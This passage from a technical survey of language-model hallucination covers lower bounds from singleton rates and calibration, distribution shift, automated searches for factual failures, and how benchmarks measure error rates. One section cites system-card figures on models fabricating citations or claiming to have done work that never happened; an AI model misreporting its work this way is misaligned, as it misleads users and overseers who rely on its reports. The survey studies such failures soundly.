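where e^(−s) is the largest possible ratio of truths to falsehoods. The last term allows for the chance that the estimate of the missing mass is off.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million documents, half of which state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and falsehoods outnumber truths by a million to one. With γ at 1%, the last two terms are 0.03% and 0.06%. The share of the model's documents that contain hallucinations must then be at least 49.9% minus its miscalibration.

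In general, this lower bound cannot be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that writes a random unseen statement with probability MF and otherwise repeats a random fact from the training data. It would be a very poor language model, but it is very nearly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most MF.

Under their theory, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because authors advertise their articles and most references therefore appear many times in the training data. They suggest that limited capacity may be to blame instead, since a model's parameters must also store many other kinds of information.

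### Judging whether an answer is valid

The 2024 bound doesn't work for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so with γ at 1% the third term is 300/364, or 82%. The bound is below zero unless more than 82% of the examples are singletons. It also doesn't cover models that answer questions or abstain.

Kalai and colleagues dealt with all three problems in 2025. In their version, each prompt c comes from a query distribution μ and has a set of valid responses V_c, which may include "I don't know", and a set of plausible errors E_c. A response r has probability p(r | c) in the training distribution and p̂(r | c) under the model. All the training data is valid. The error rate, err, is the probability that a response sampled from p̂ is a hallucination.

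The proof compares answering a question with judging whether someone else's answer is valid. In the judging test, half of the items come from the training distribution, and the other half pair a prompt from μ with a random error. A language model can take this test without any extra training. Let K be the smallest number of errors available for any prompt. The judge accepts a response if p̂(r | c) is above 1/K and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 relates the judge's error rate, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid"), to the model's own:

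err ≥ 2·err_iiv − k/K − δ,

where k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The shortfall in calibration, δ, is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the responses the judge accepts and the probability that the training distribution gives them.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting an error. Any particular erroneous response to a prompt c appears in the test with probability at most μ(c)/(2K), but the model produces it with probability above μ(c)/K, since otherwise the judge would have rejected it. So accepted errors contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

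Second, the judge may reject valid responses. Let B be the set of all responses it rejects. Training data is always valid and makes up half of the test, so these mistakes contribute p(B)/2 to err_iiv, and therefore p(B) to 2 · err_iiv. The model produces responses in B with probability at least p(B) − δ. At most k/K of this probability falls on valid responses, because each prompt has at most k of them and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/K. So the model produces errors in B with probability at least p(B) − δ − k/K. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

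The judge also shows why some mistakes are more common than others. It can easily recognise a misspelled greeting as invalid, and base models rarely misspell greetings. But it has no information for judging whether a birthday is correct when the person does not appear in the training data.

### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%

Theorem 2 applies this to arbitrary facts. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" is always acceptable. For a person absent from the training data, the judge's error rate averages one half whether it accepts every date, rejects every date or accepts only some, since the correct date could be any of them. The bound doubles that rate to one, so nearly the whole missing mass turns into errors.

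The theorem states the result in terms of the singleton rate sr, the number of prompts answered exactly once in the N training examples, divided by N. With probability at least 99%, every training algorithm satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ.

The numerator in 2/K is 2 because each prompt has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the training data and in the random answers. For birthdays, K is 364, so 2/K is 0.55%. The next table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

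| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on the error rate | Upper bound for the best calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10^8 | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10^10 | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

If the model isn't perfectly calibrated, δ must be subtracted from the lower bound. The bound is then about 18% minus δ with 10^8 examples and about 8% minus δ with 10^6. Below about 330,000 examples, it is negative even for a calibrated model. The proof can't rule out low error rates when N is small because its allowance for chance is generous, so the smaller bound doesn't mean that models with less data make fewer errors.

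The upper bound comes from an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data. On unfamiliar prompts, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is exactly calibrated, and with probability at least 99% its error rate is at most

sr − sr/(L + 1) + 13/√N,

where L is the largest number of errors for any prompt. The second term reflects lucky guesses, one in 365 for birthdays. So with 10^8 examples, the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve is somewhere between 18.0% and 20.1%.

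Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, not the number of different facts. Their introduction is easy to misread on this point, because it says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one can expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. Suppose that eight of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different obscure person's. Two of the three people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate likewise weights each question by how often people ask it.

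### Why a base model guesses

Developers train base models to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Kalai and colleagues show with a short calculation that this tends to make δ small. Let A be the set of responses that the judge accepts. Without prompts, one can multiply the model's probability for everything in A by a factor s and then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

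−p(A)·ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(A)).

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), and its magnitude is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment hasn't finished training. The same reasoning works with prompts.

A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero. A developer can estimate δ by comparing how often training examples pass the judge's threshold with how often the model's own outputs do. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test isn't the kind used in their theorem.

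Abstaining on every unfamiliar question makes a model miscalibrated. Suppose every training example contains an answer, and 20% of queries are about people missing from the data. A model answers the other 80% correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest. The judge accepts all of its replies, so p̂(A) is 100%. The training distribution never abstains, so p(A) is only 80%. The difference, δ, is 20%, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%, so the bound allows the model's true error rate of zero.

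A poorly calibrated model can still make many errors. Another model might confidently name a single date for each unfamiliar person. Its δ is also about 20%, and the bound again falls to about zero, but it is wrong for 364 out of 365 of those people.

When models have no "I don't know" option, a lower bound on their error rate holds even without calibration. For questions with one right answer among at least C choices, Theorem 3 gives err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt, where opt is the lowest error rate of any judge built from that type of model. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time. The bound depends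 on the type of model, and a model that uses the whole sentence avoids it.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. Even a base model would make no errors if it exactly matched an error-free training distribution, though Kalai and colleagues note that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. Further training can teach a model to abstain, but it may not do so if the developer's tests reward guessing.

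### How the bound shrinks with more data

The minimum error rate depends on the amount of training data. For any fixed query distribution, the singleton rate tends to zero as the data grows, because it follows the missing mass. In the earlier example of four questions with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, the expected singleton rate is about 0.7% after 49 examples and below one in a million after 1,000. Theorem 2 is therefore consistent with the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues that enough data makes the probability of failure arbitrarily small.

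Kalai and Vempala mention that under power laws, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. The minimum error rate can still fall as the dataset grows, because it depends on the singleton rate, which divides the number of these items by all N examples rather than by the number of distinct items. Under Zipf's law with exponent 2, about half of the distinct questions appear only once at every large sample size, but the number of distinct questions grows only with the square root of N. The singleton rate therefore falls as about 0.69/√N, which is about 0.007% with 10^8 examples. With an exponent close to 1, it falls extremely slowly, as the missing mass does.

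### Models that go beyond their training data

Calibration forces a model to guess, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If this rate is above zero, then under their assumptions the model almost certainly has a nonzero probability of hallucinating, whether or not it is calibrated.

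To prove this, suppose there are at most K true statements in total and |U| statements absent from the training data. By assumption, each unseen statement has the same probability q of being true. The expected number of true unseen statements is q|U|, which can't exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. Any unseen statement the model might produce is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, which is close to 1 when K is much smaller than |U|.

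This is still an existence result. Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that a model which gives every string some positive probability must sometimes hallucinate, and that this matters little if the probability is tiny. Das and Srivastava therefore also prove a bound on the rate. With probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|)).

If there are a million unseen statements for every possible truth, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the innovation is false. A second bound from the same paper holds with higher probability than the first can, 1 − K/|U|, but it guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, or about a millionth with a million facts.

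Neither formula includes the amount of training data. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. This holds if the innovation rate is fixed, but a developer can use more data to build a model that innovates less. A model that only repeats its training data has an innovation rate of zero. The rate stays at zero if the model says "I don't know" in all other cases, as long as that reply also appears in the data.

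The equal-probability assumption matters even more here than in the calibrated case. A model that has learned addition innovates whenever it gives a sum absent from its training data, and it can be right every time. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because 17 + 38 = 55 and 17 + 38 = 56 aren't equally likely to be true. So the result limits what a model can do with arbitrary facts, but doesn't show that all generalisation leads to hallucination.

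Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models that choose each word based on the previous one to six words. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews. One human and four language models then judged whether the new outputs were reviews, with the human labelling about 900 of them. For every judge, the share of outputs that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But an output can fail this test by being gibberish, and a well-written review of a meal that nobody ate would pass, so the test is weak evidence about plausible falsehoods.

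### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They took facts about films from IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from near zero to 100% by repeating some facts more than others. They then trained simple models on 10,000 sampled facts and had each model generate 10,000 new ones. These models choose each entry based on the one before it, so they can easily pair a film with the wrong director.

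The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. A hallucination rate of half the singleton rate is consistent with the bound if miscalibration accounts for the difference, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide rather than checking it strictly, because the size of the effects varied a lot between models and datasets.

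They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting some training examples an extra time. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect disappeared once they had duplicated every example, because the relative frequencies were then the same as in the original data.

In the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns further trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies with seven details each, at singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. In one T5-small run with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy at completing prompts such as a person's birthday stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

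The timing of the repetition mattered in a way the theory doesn't predict. Repeating examples late in training reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Repeating them early reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8–10%. Repeating them both early and late gave little or no benefit in any of the four models.

These hallucination rates come from models writing freely, as in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. A model can lower such a rate by repeating a few facts it knows well, and Miao and Kearns warn that their method may push models towards the duplicated facts. That doesn't help someone who asks for a particular person's birthday. Accuracy on prompts is the more relevant measure for that user, and the intervention didn't improve it.

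*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that miscalibration can also increase hallucinations. In that study, the miscalibration came from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence a model. Both findings are compatible with the theorem, because its lower bound applies only to calibrated models. An uncalibrated model may hallucinate either less or more.

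### Guesses that turn out to be true

Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, almost everything a model states beyond its training data is false, so it could make almost no scientific discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It adds a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model's output on the frontier would average one falsehood per discovery. At 10%, it would average nine. The paper's bounds on the expected rate of discovery rise with the singleton rate, as does the bound on hallucination.

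They tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. A singleton was a set of chemical elements that occurred only once in the training data. Within 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of the test materials when the training data contained no singletons, and for 27.8% when it contained only singletons. A similar test on DNA sequences showed the same trend.

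On unseen materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the singleton rate. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times, its calibration error rose with the singleton rate and the trend in discoveries disappeared. This fits their theory, in which miscalibration weakens the guaranteed minimum rate of discovery.

The experiment doesn't test Kalai and Vempala's bound numerically, though. The Good–Turing estimate works for a random sample, but the researchers selected examples to reach each singleton rate. They also counted sets of elements instead of individual facts, so water and hydrogen peroxide, which both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, would count as two occurrences of one set. They credited the model only for the exact formula on record, so a different material with the requested properties wouldn't count as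 a discovery.

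## When users ask different questions from those in the training data

Theorem 21 guarantees a low probability of failure only if users' queries come from the same distribution as the training queries. Suzuki and colleagues leave other cases, which learning theorists call distribution shift, outside the scope of their paper. Kalai and colleagues also assume a shared distribution of prompts in their lower bound, but they call this assumption unrealistic and write that one may expect even higher error rates when it does not hold.

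### Two bounds on the error after a shift

Let P be the distribution of training queries, Q the distribution of queries users ask, and B the set of queries on which the trained model fails. The probability of hallucination is P(B) for queries drawn from P and Q(B) for queries drawn from Q.

One measure of the shift is the total variation distance, TV. It is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all the queries x that became more common. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no queries in common. The change in the error, Q(B) − P(B), is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the failing queries alone, which can't exceed the sum of all the increases. So

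Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV.

Another measure is the largest ratio Λ by which any query became more common. By definition, Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x) for every x, and adding this up over the failing queries gives

Q(B) ≤ Λ·P(B).

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves both inequalities for the inputs on which a program abstains, but the same short proofs work for any fixed set of inputs.

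Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of queries from the training distribution. If no query becomes more than 50 times as common among users, the error rate on their queries is at most 5%, which it reaches when every failing query becomes 50 times as common. The total variation distance between the training and user distributions can then be as small as 4.9%, so errors can become 50 times as frequent while about 95% of users' questions still follow the training distribution.

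The next table compares this shift with others for the same model. In each case, the old queries not mentioned in the description either keep their relative frequencies or disappear.

| Shift | Error in use | Total variation bound | Ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failing queries become 50 times as common | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Users ask only queries that made up 2% of the old total, including all the failing ones | 5% | 98.1% | 5% |
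| Users ask only queries that made up half of the old total, including half of the failing ones | 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% of queries are new, and the model fails on all of them | 1.1% | 1.1% | None |

The error rate can stay the same after a large shift in the questions users ask, or multiply after a small one. The bound based on the ratio of each question's new probability to its old probability fails for new questions, because their old probability was zero.

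Theorem 21 still works if the developer knows an upper limit on Λ. With Λ = 50, an error below 0.02% on the training distribution is enough to keep the error in use below 1%. But under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.23, a rote memoriser needs over a billion times as much data to divide its error by 50.

No amount of data from P helps the memoriser with queries that never occur under P. Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that much of the theory assumes a limit on the ratio. Without that limit, the distributions may not overlap at all, and the usual learning guarantees are impossible.

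### New events and changed answers

Training data can't contain questions about events that happened after it was collected. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about events reported between 2021 and 2025, such as when an actor died. They instructed the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. A grading program scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped.

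Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 0.05 on questions about events after December 2024, but it declined to answer 95% of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.19 on questions about events after September 2023 and declined only 32%. At most 19% of those questions can have earned it any points, so it must have answered at least 49% of them and earned no points. Neither model could have learned the answers, and the difference in their errors came mostly from how often they declined to answer.

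Both bounds also assume that the correct answers stay the same. Bowen Xu gives the example of a system that has learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, when it is now Beijing. Such an answer becomes wrong even if people ask the question as often as before.

Putting the date in every query would keep the ground truth fixed, but every query in use would then have a date later than any in the training data. The total variation distance would be 1, and neither bound would help. A model that ignores the date can still be right about everything that hasn't changed, but it can't learn from old data which answers have changed.

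These errors can be hard to notice. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for intervention. The model relied on outdated American standards and expressed no uncertainty, though the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. Developers can retrain a model on newer text, but Mohsin and colleagues point out that it may then lose older knowledge.

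### Users who choose what to ask

A specialist who asks about only a few subjects may see far more errors than the average user if the model fails more often on those subjects. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real conversations with 25 models. Hallucination rates were highest for mathematics and dates, at 60% each, and the next highest rate for any topic was 42%.

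How often models make errors depends on the kind of question as well as its subject. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, every model made errors on questions with false premises or confusing wording, while plain factual questions caused the fewest errors.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. In 42% of them the model got a numeric threshold wrong, in 24% it got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, and in 10% it fabricated an attribution. Cardiologists need exact thresholds and recommendations, which a patient who wants a general explanation might never ask for.

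People may also ask a model mainly what they can't easily look up, which is the second shift in the table. Suppose someone has 1,000 questions and can quickly look up all but 20. The model would get only one of the 1,000 wrong, and that one is among the 20. If they ask the model all 1,000 questions, its error rate is 0.1%. If they ask it only the 20, which is a sensible way to use it, its error rate is 5%, or 50 times higher. They would also find it hard to check the wrong answer.

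The questions people ask also depend on the model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both might correctly conclude that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the stronger one can do all mathematics. If the user then asks the weaker model only arithmetic questions, and asks the stronger one equal numbers of questions on all three subjects, the weaker model never fails and the stronger one fails on a third of its questions.

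Vafa and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 judgments about how a model's answer to one question changes what people expect of it on another. They used these judgments to predict which questions people would give to real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose, because people became overconfident after a short interaction.

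This is a problem for companies that test a new model on questions people asked the old one. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 this way, though for disallowed content rather than factual errors. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had GPT-5.5 write the last reply. The queries are realistic, but people may soon ask the new model harder questions if they expect more of it.

Simulated users are a weaker substitute for real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found significantly more reported hallucinations in conversations with people than in those with simulated users. The paper attributes this to people asking for specific things, such as a weather forecast or a web address. But the participants judged their own conversations, while outside annotators judged the simulated ones, so some of the difference may come from who judged them.

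### People who look for failures

Some users want the model to fail. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) automated the search for factual errors. Their program first asks the model questions about 40 random paragraphs from Wikipedia. It then finds paragraphs similar in content to those that caused the most errors, asks about them, and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

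DeepSeek-V3 failed on 42% of the questions from this search and 26% of an equal number from an earlier automated method. Across all the models tested, the averages were 38% and 30%. The earlier method also looks for difficult questions, so the failure rates for a determined searcher and an ordinary user probably differ by more than this. Because both methods look for difficult questions, their failure rates are a poor estimate of how often models fail in everyday use. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests of emotionally sensitive conversations, which it built around cases that its models handled badly.

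Goldwasser and colleagues observe that an adversary who has found one error can repeat it. If Q puts all its probability on a query where the model fails, the hallucination probability is 100%, however low it was under P. The highest hallucination probability over all possible Q is therefore 100% if the model fails on at least one input, and zero if it fails on none.

The existence results matter when someone deliberately searches for a question the model gets wrong. Theorem 21 applies to a query distribution fixed before training, but this person chooses the query after seeing the model. They need only one failing input to exist, and for some ground truths the diagonal argument proves that one always does.

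The theorem doesn't show how long the search will take. Someone who draws queries at random from P and can recognise a wrong answer will need 1,000 attempts on average if the error rate is 0.1%, and a million if it is one in a million. Reducing the error rate makes the search longer, but a program could still make a million attempts.

The developer can correct each reported failure. With the ground truth from Theorem 8, the corrected model would still fail on infinitely many other inputs, so the searcher could keep finding failures indefinitely. But for some other ground truths, a model can be right on every input. If abstaining is acceptable, a model can avoid failure whatever the ground truth by abstaining on every query. We already know without a theorem that current chatbots fail on some inputs.

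Some theorists study adversaries with limited control. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), the adversary can make no input more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under the uniform distribution, so it can't concentrate on one bad case. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) describes a version that allows any starting distribution and an adversary who chooses each question based on what has happened so far. The limit 1/σ is the same as Λ. If the starting distribution is P and Λ is 50, the model with a 0.1% error rate fails on each question with probability at most 5%, even against this adversary. The bound doesn't apply to someone who can type any question into a chatbot.

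Abstention can also protect against an unrestricted adversary in some settings. Goldwasser and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions whose answers follow some rule from a known class. Their algorithm learns a rule from the training data, then receives a batch of new queries without answers. It looks for other rules that agree with the training data but disagree with the learned rule on many of the new queries, and it abstains wherever the rules disagree. If an adversary fills the batch with copies of one query that the learned rule gets wrong, the true rule disagrees with the learned one on every copy, and that disagreement can lead the algorithm to abstain.

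The guarantee depends on d, the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs its rules can label in every possible combination. With d = 10, a million training examples and a million new queries, there is a 99% chance that the algorithm errs on at most 6.8% of queries from Q and abstains on at most 3.4% of queries from P. It may still abstain on nearly every query from Q. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, d is as large as the number of facts, so the guarantee is useless until the training data far exceeds that number.

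### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu argued in October 2025, without relying on the diagonal argument, that distribution shift makes hallucination inevitable. He defines an open world as one in which a system faces unbounded space, time and tasks, so the future may not resemble the past. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

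He accepts that the theorems of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli are valid within their framework, and agrees with their conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. But he rejects their justification, partly because they count every error as a hallucination. In his example, a tester asks a model for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester says the answer is 3. Once the model learns to answer 3, the tester changes the answer to 4. The model will always be wrong, but only because the tester keeps changing the answer.

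He also accepts Suzuki and colleagues' result when the training and test distributions match, but doubts that anyone can count on them matching outside a restricted domain.

He attributes errors to three sources. The first is outdated knowledge, where the answer was once correct, and he doesn't count this as hallucination. The second is false memorisation, where a model contradicts its own training data. This is hallucination, but developers can in principle correct it. The third is false generalisation, where a model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. He considers this kind of hallucination inevitable.

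The argument shows that no finite experience can guarantee correct answers to all future questions. A model could still generalise correctly without that guarantee, so the argument doesn't show that errors must occur, let alone that they occur often. The paper specifies no query distribution and gives no lower bound on the error rate. It also states that hallucinations can often become rare or negligible in sufficiently restricted domains.

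A model could still avoid false generalisation by answering "I don't know" to everything outside its records. Bowen Xu objects that nobody wants such a machine. That is a good reason not to build one, but it means hallucination results from making a system useful and is not logically necessary.

There is also some tension with his objection that chatbots accept only finitely many inputs, so enough data could in theory remove all errors. If the inputs are finite in number and outdated answers don't count, errors can be inevitable only because it is impossible to collect all the data. Suzuki and colleagues would describe the same errors as a problem with the data.

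### Errors per query and errors per person

Even without any shift, a low error rate per query can expose people to many errors. If each query fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model answers 0.1% of questions wrongly, a person who asks 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 to bring that chance down to 1%.

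The 63% chance of at least one error in 1,000 answers assumes that errors are independent. If someone asks the same question 1,000 times and the model always gives the same answer, the chance of any error is 0.1%, but any error means all 1,000 answers are wrong. The expected number of errors is one in both cases.

A single answer can also contain many claims. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response. If errors were independent and every response had the same number of claims, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error. The chart shows that 4.8% of responses contained a major error. Since that figure leaves out minor errors, it isn't clear how much of the gap between 29% and 4.8% comes from errors clustering in the same responses.

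Longer answers can offset an improvement in accuracy. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were about 23% better than its predecessor's, but the chance of an error in a response fell by only 3% because the new model puts more facts into each answer. If this means each claim was 23% less likely to be wrong, about 26% more claims per response would explain the difference, as long as errors are rare and independent.

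### Long tasks

An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, can run into this problem within a single task. If a task has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of error, about 63% of such tasks will contain at least one error.

Errors may also cause further errors. Mohsin and colleagues point out that a model learns from text written by others, but when it writes, it continues from its own earlier output. A mistake in that output becomes part of the next input, so the model can cause its own distribution shift, in which the input is unlike anything in the training data.

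Suppose the error rate rises from 0.1% to 5% per step after the first mistake. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is still 63%, but the average number of errors rises from one to about 19.

But the agent may catch its mistakes, for example by running the program it wrote. If it finds and fixes 90% of errors before they affect anything, the chance that an error survives falls from 63% to about 10%. Bowen Xu objects that a second model trained to detect errors must also generalise and will sometimes be wrong, so using one only moves the problem to the second model. This objection rules out a perfect detector of this kind, but an imperfect one can still reduce the error rate, especially if it fails on different inputs from the first model.

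Checkers can also flag correct answers. In the cardiology study, a checker flagged 606 possible hallucinations, of which 284 were real and 235 were mistakes by the checker. Most of the others reflected differences between sources, and 37 came from different versions of the guidelines. An agent that redid its work after every flag would often have replaced a correct answer. Items flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one.

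## Error rates measured on benchmarks and in real use

Researchers estimate a model's hallucination probability by asking it a sample of questions, judging its answers and dividing the number of failures by some total. Published rates for recent models run from below 1% to above 50%. The models differ, but much of this range comes from which questions researchers ask, what they count as one error, who judges the answers and which total they divide by.

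### Questions, claims and denominators

The choice of questions can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, compares GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking on what OpenAI calls deception. This includes fabricating facts or citations and claiming to have done work that never happened. In real ChatGPT traffic, the newer model was deceptive 1.6% of the time and the older one 7.7%. But when OpenAI asked about charts and left out the images, the newer model tried to answer 54% of the time and the older one 34%.

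Researchers can report the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim, which is usually much higher. According to the news site Aigazine, which read both figures from charts in the GPT-5.2 system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error.

As with GPT-5.5, the size of the improvement depends on whether errors are measured per claim or per response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error.

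The wording of such comparisons can also be ambiguous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's claims are 23% "more likely to be factually correct" than its predecessor's. Taken literally, this would mean the predecessor got at most 81% of its claims right, since GPT-5.5 can't be right more than 100% of the time. OpenAI more likely meant that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

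Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. In one case, most of the models it asked wrongly identified an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of answers, since 39 errors would be about 10% of 400 answers but about 0.1% of 40,000.

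Error rates can also count abstentions as failures. In mid-2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked 11 chatbots about false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the false claim 28.49% of the time, gave no answer 11.51%, and debunked it 60%. NewsGuard added the first two figures to get a "fail rate" of 40%. If "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, the hallucination rate on these questions is about 28%.

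### Errors made by the grader

OpenAI has another language model with web access look for factual errors in ChatGPT's responses. Suppose a grader of this kind catches a share s of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags a share f of the right ones. If the true error rate is r, the measured rate is

s·r + f·(1 − r).

If a grader flags 90% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, a model that is wrong 1% of the time gets a measured error rate of 1.89%, and a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time gets 1.09%. The second model makes a tenth as many errors but appears to make only 42% fewer, and about 92% of its flagged answers are right. Researchers can calculate the true error rate from the measured one if they know how often the grader flags wrong answers and right answers. To find those two rates, people must check a sample of the answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

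To protect users' privacy, OpenAI removes details that could identify people before it analyses conversations. This can cause responses to be wrongly flagged as fabricated. In tests on representative conversations, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details caused some of these flags and may have affected the two models differently.

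### What a sample without errors can show

Even with a perfect grader, a finite sample leaves some uncertainty. If a model's true error rate is p, the probability that it makes no errors on n random queries is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 queries and no errors, the limit is 0.0998%, so the result can't distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. To support a rate below one in a million, a developer would need about three million random queries without an error.

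The limit also assumes that the grader catches every error. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 answers with no flagged errors support a limit of about 0.2%. The limit applies only to queries from the same distribution as those tested.

Comparing two models' error rates can take thousands of responses. Aigazine read OpenAI's charts as showing a major error in 5.8% of responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking and 7.3% from GPT-5 Thinking. If those were the true rates, a standard test at the 5% significance level would need about 4,300 responses from each model, on separate random prompts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting individual claims instead of responses gives a larger sample but adds less information than one might expect, because ten claims about the same obscure person may all be wrong for the same reason.

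### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without searching the web, and they may decline to answer.

The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is the guessing rate defined as

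wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

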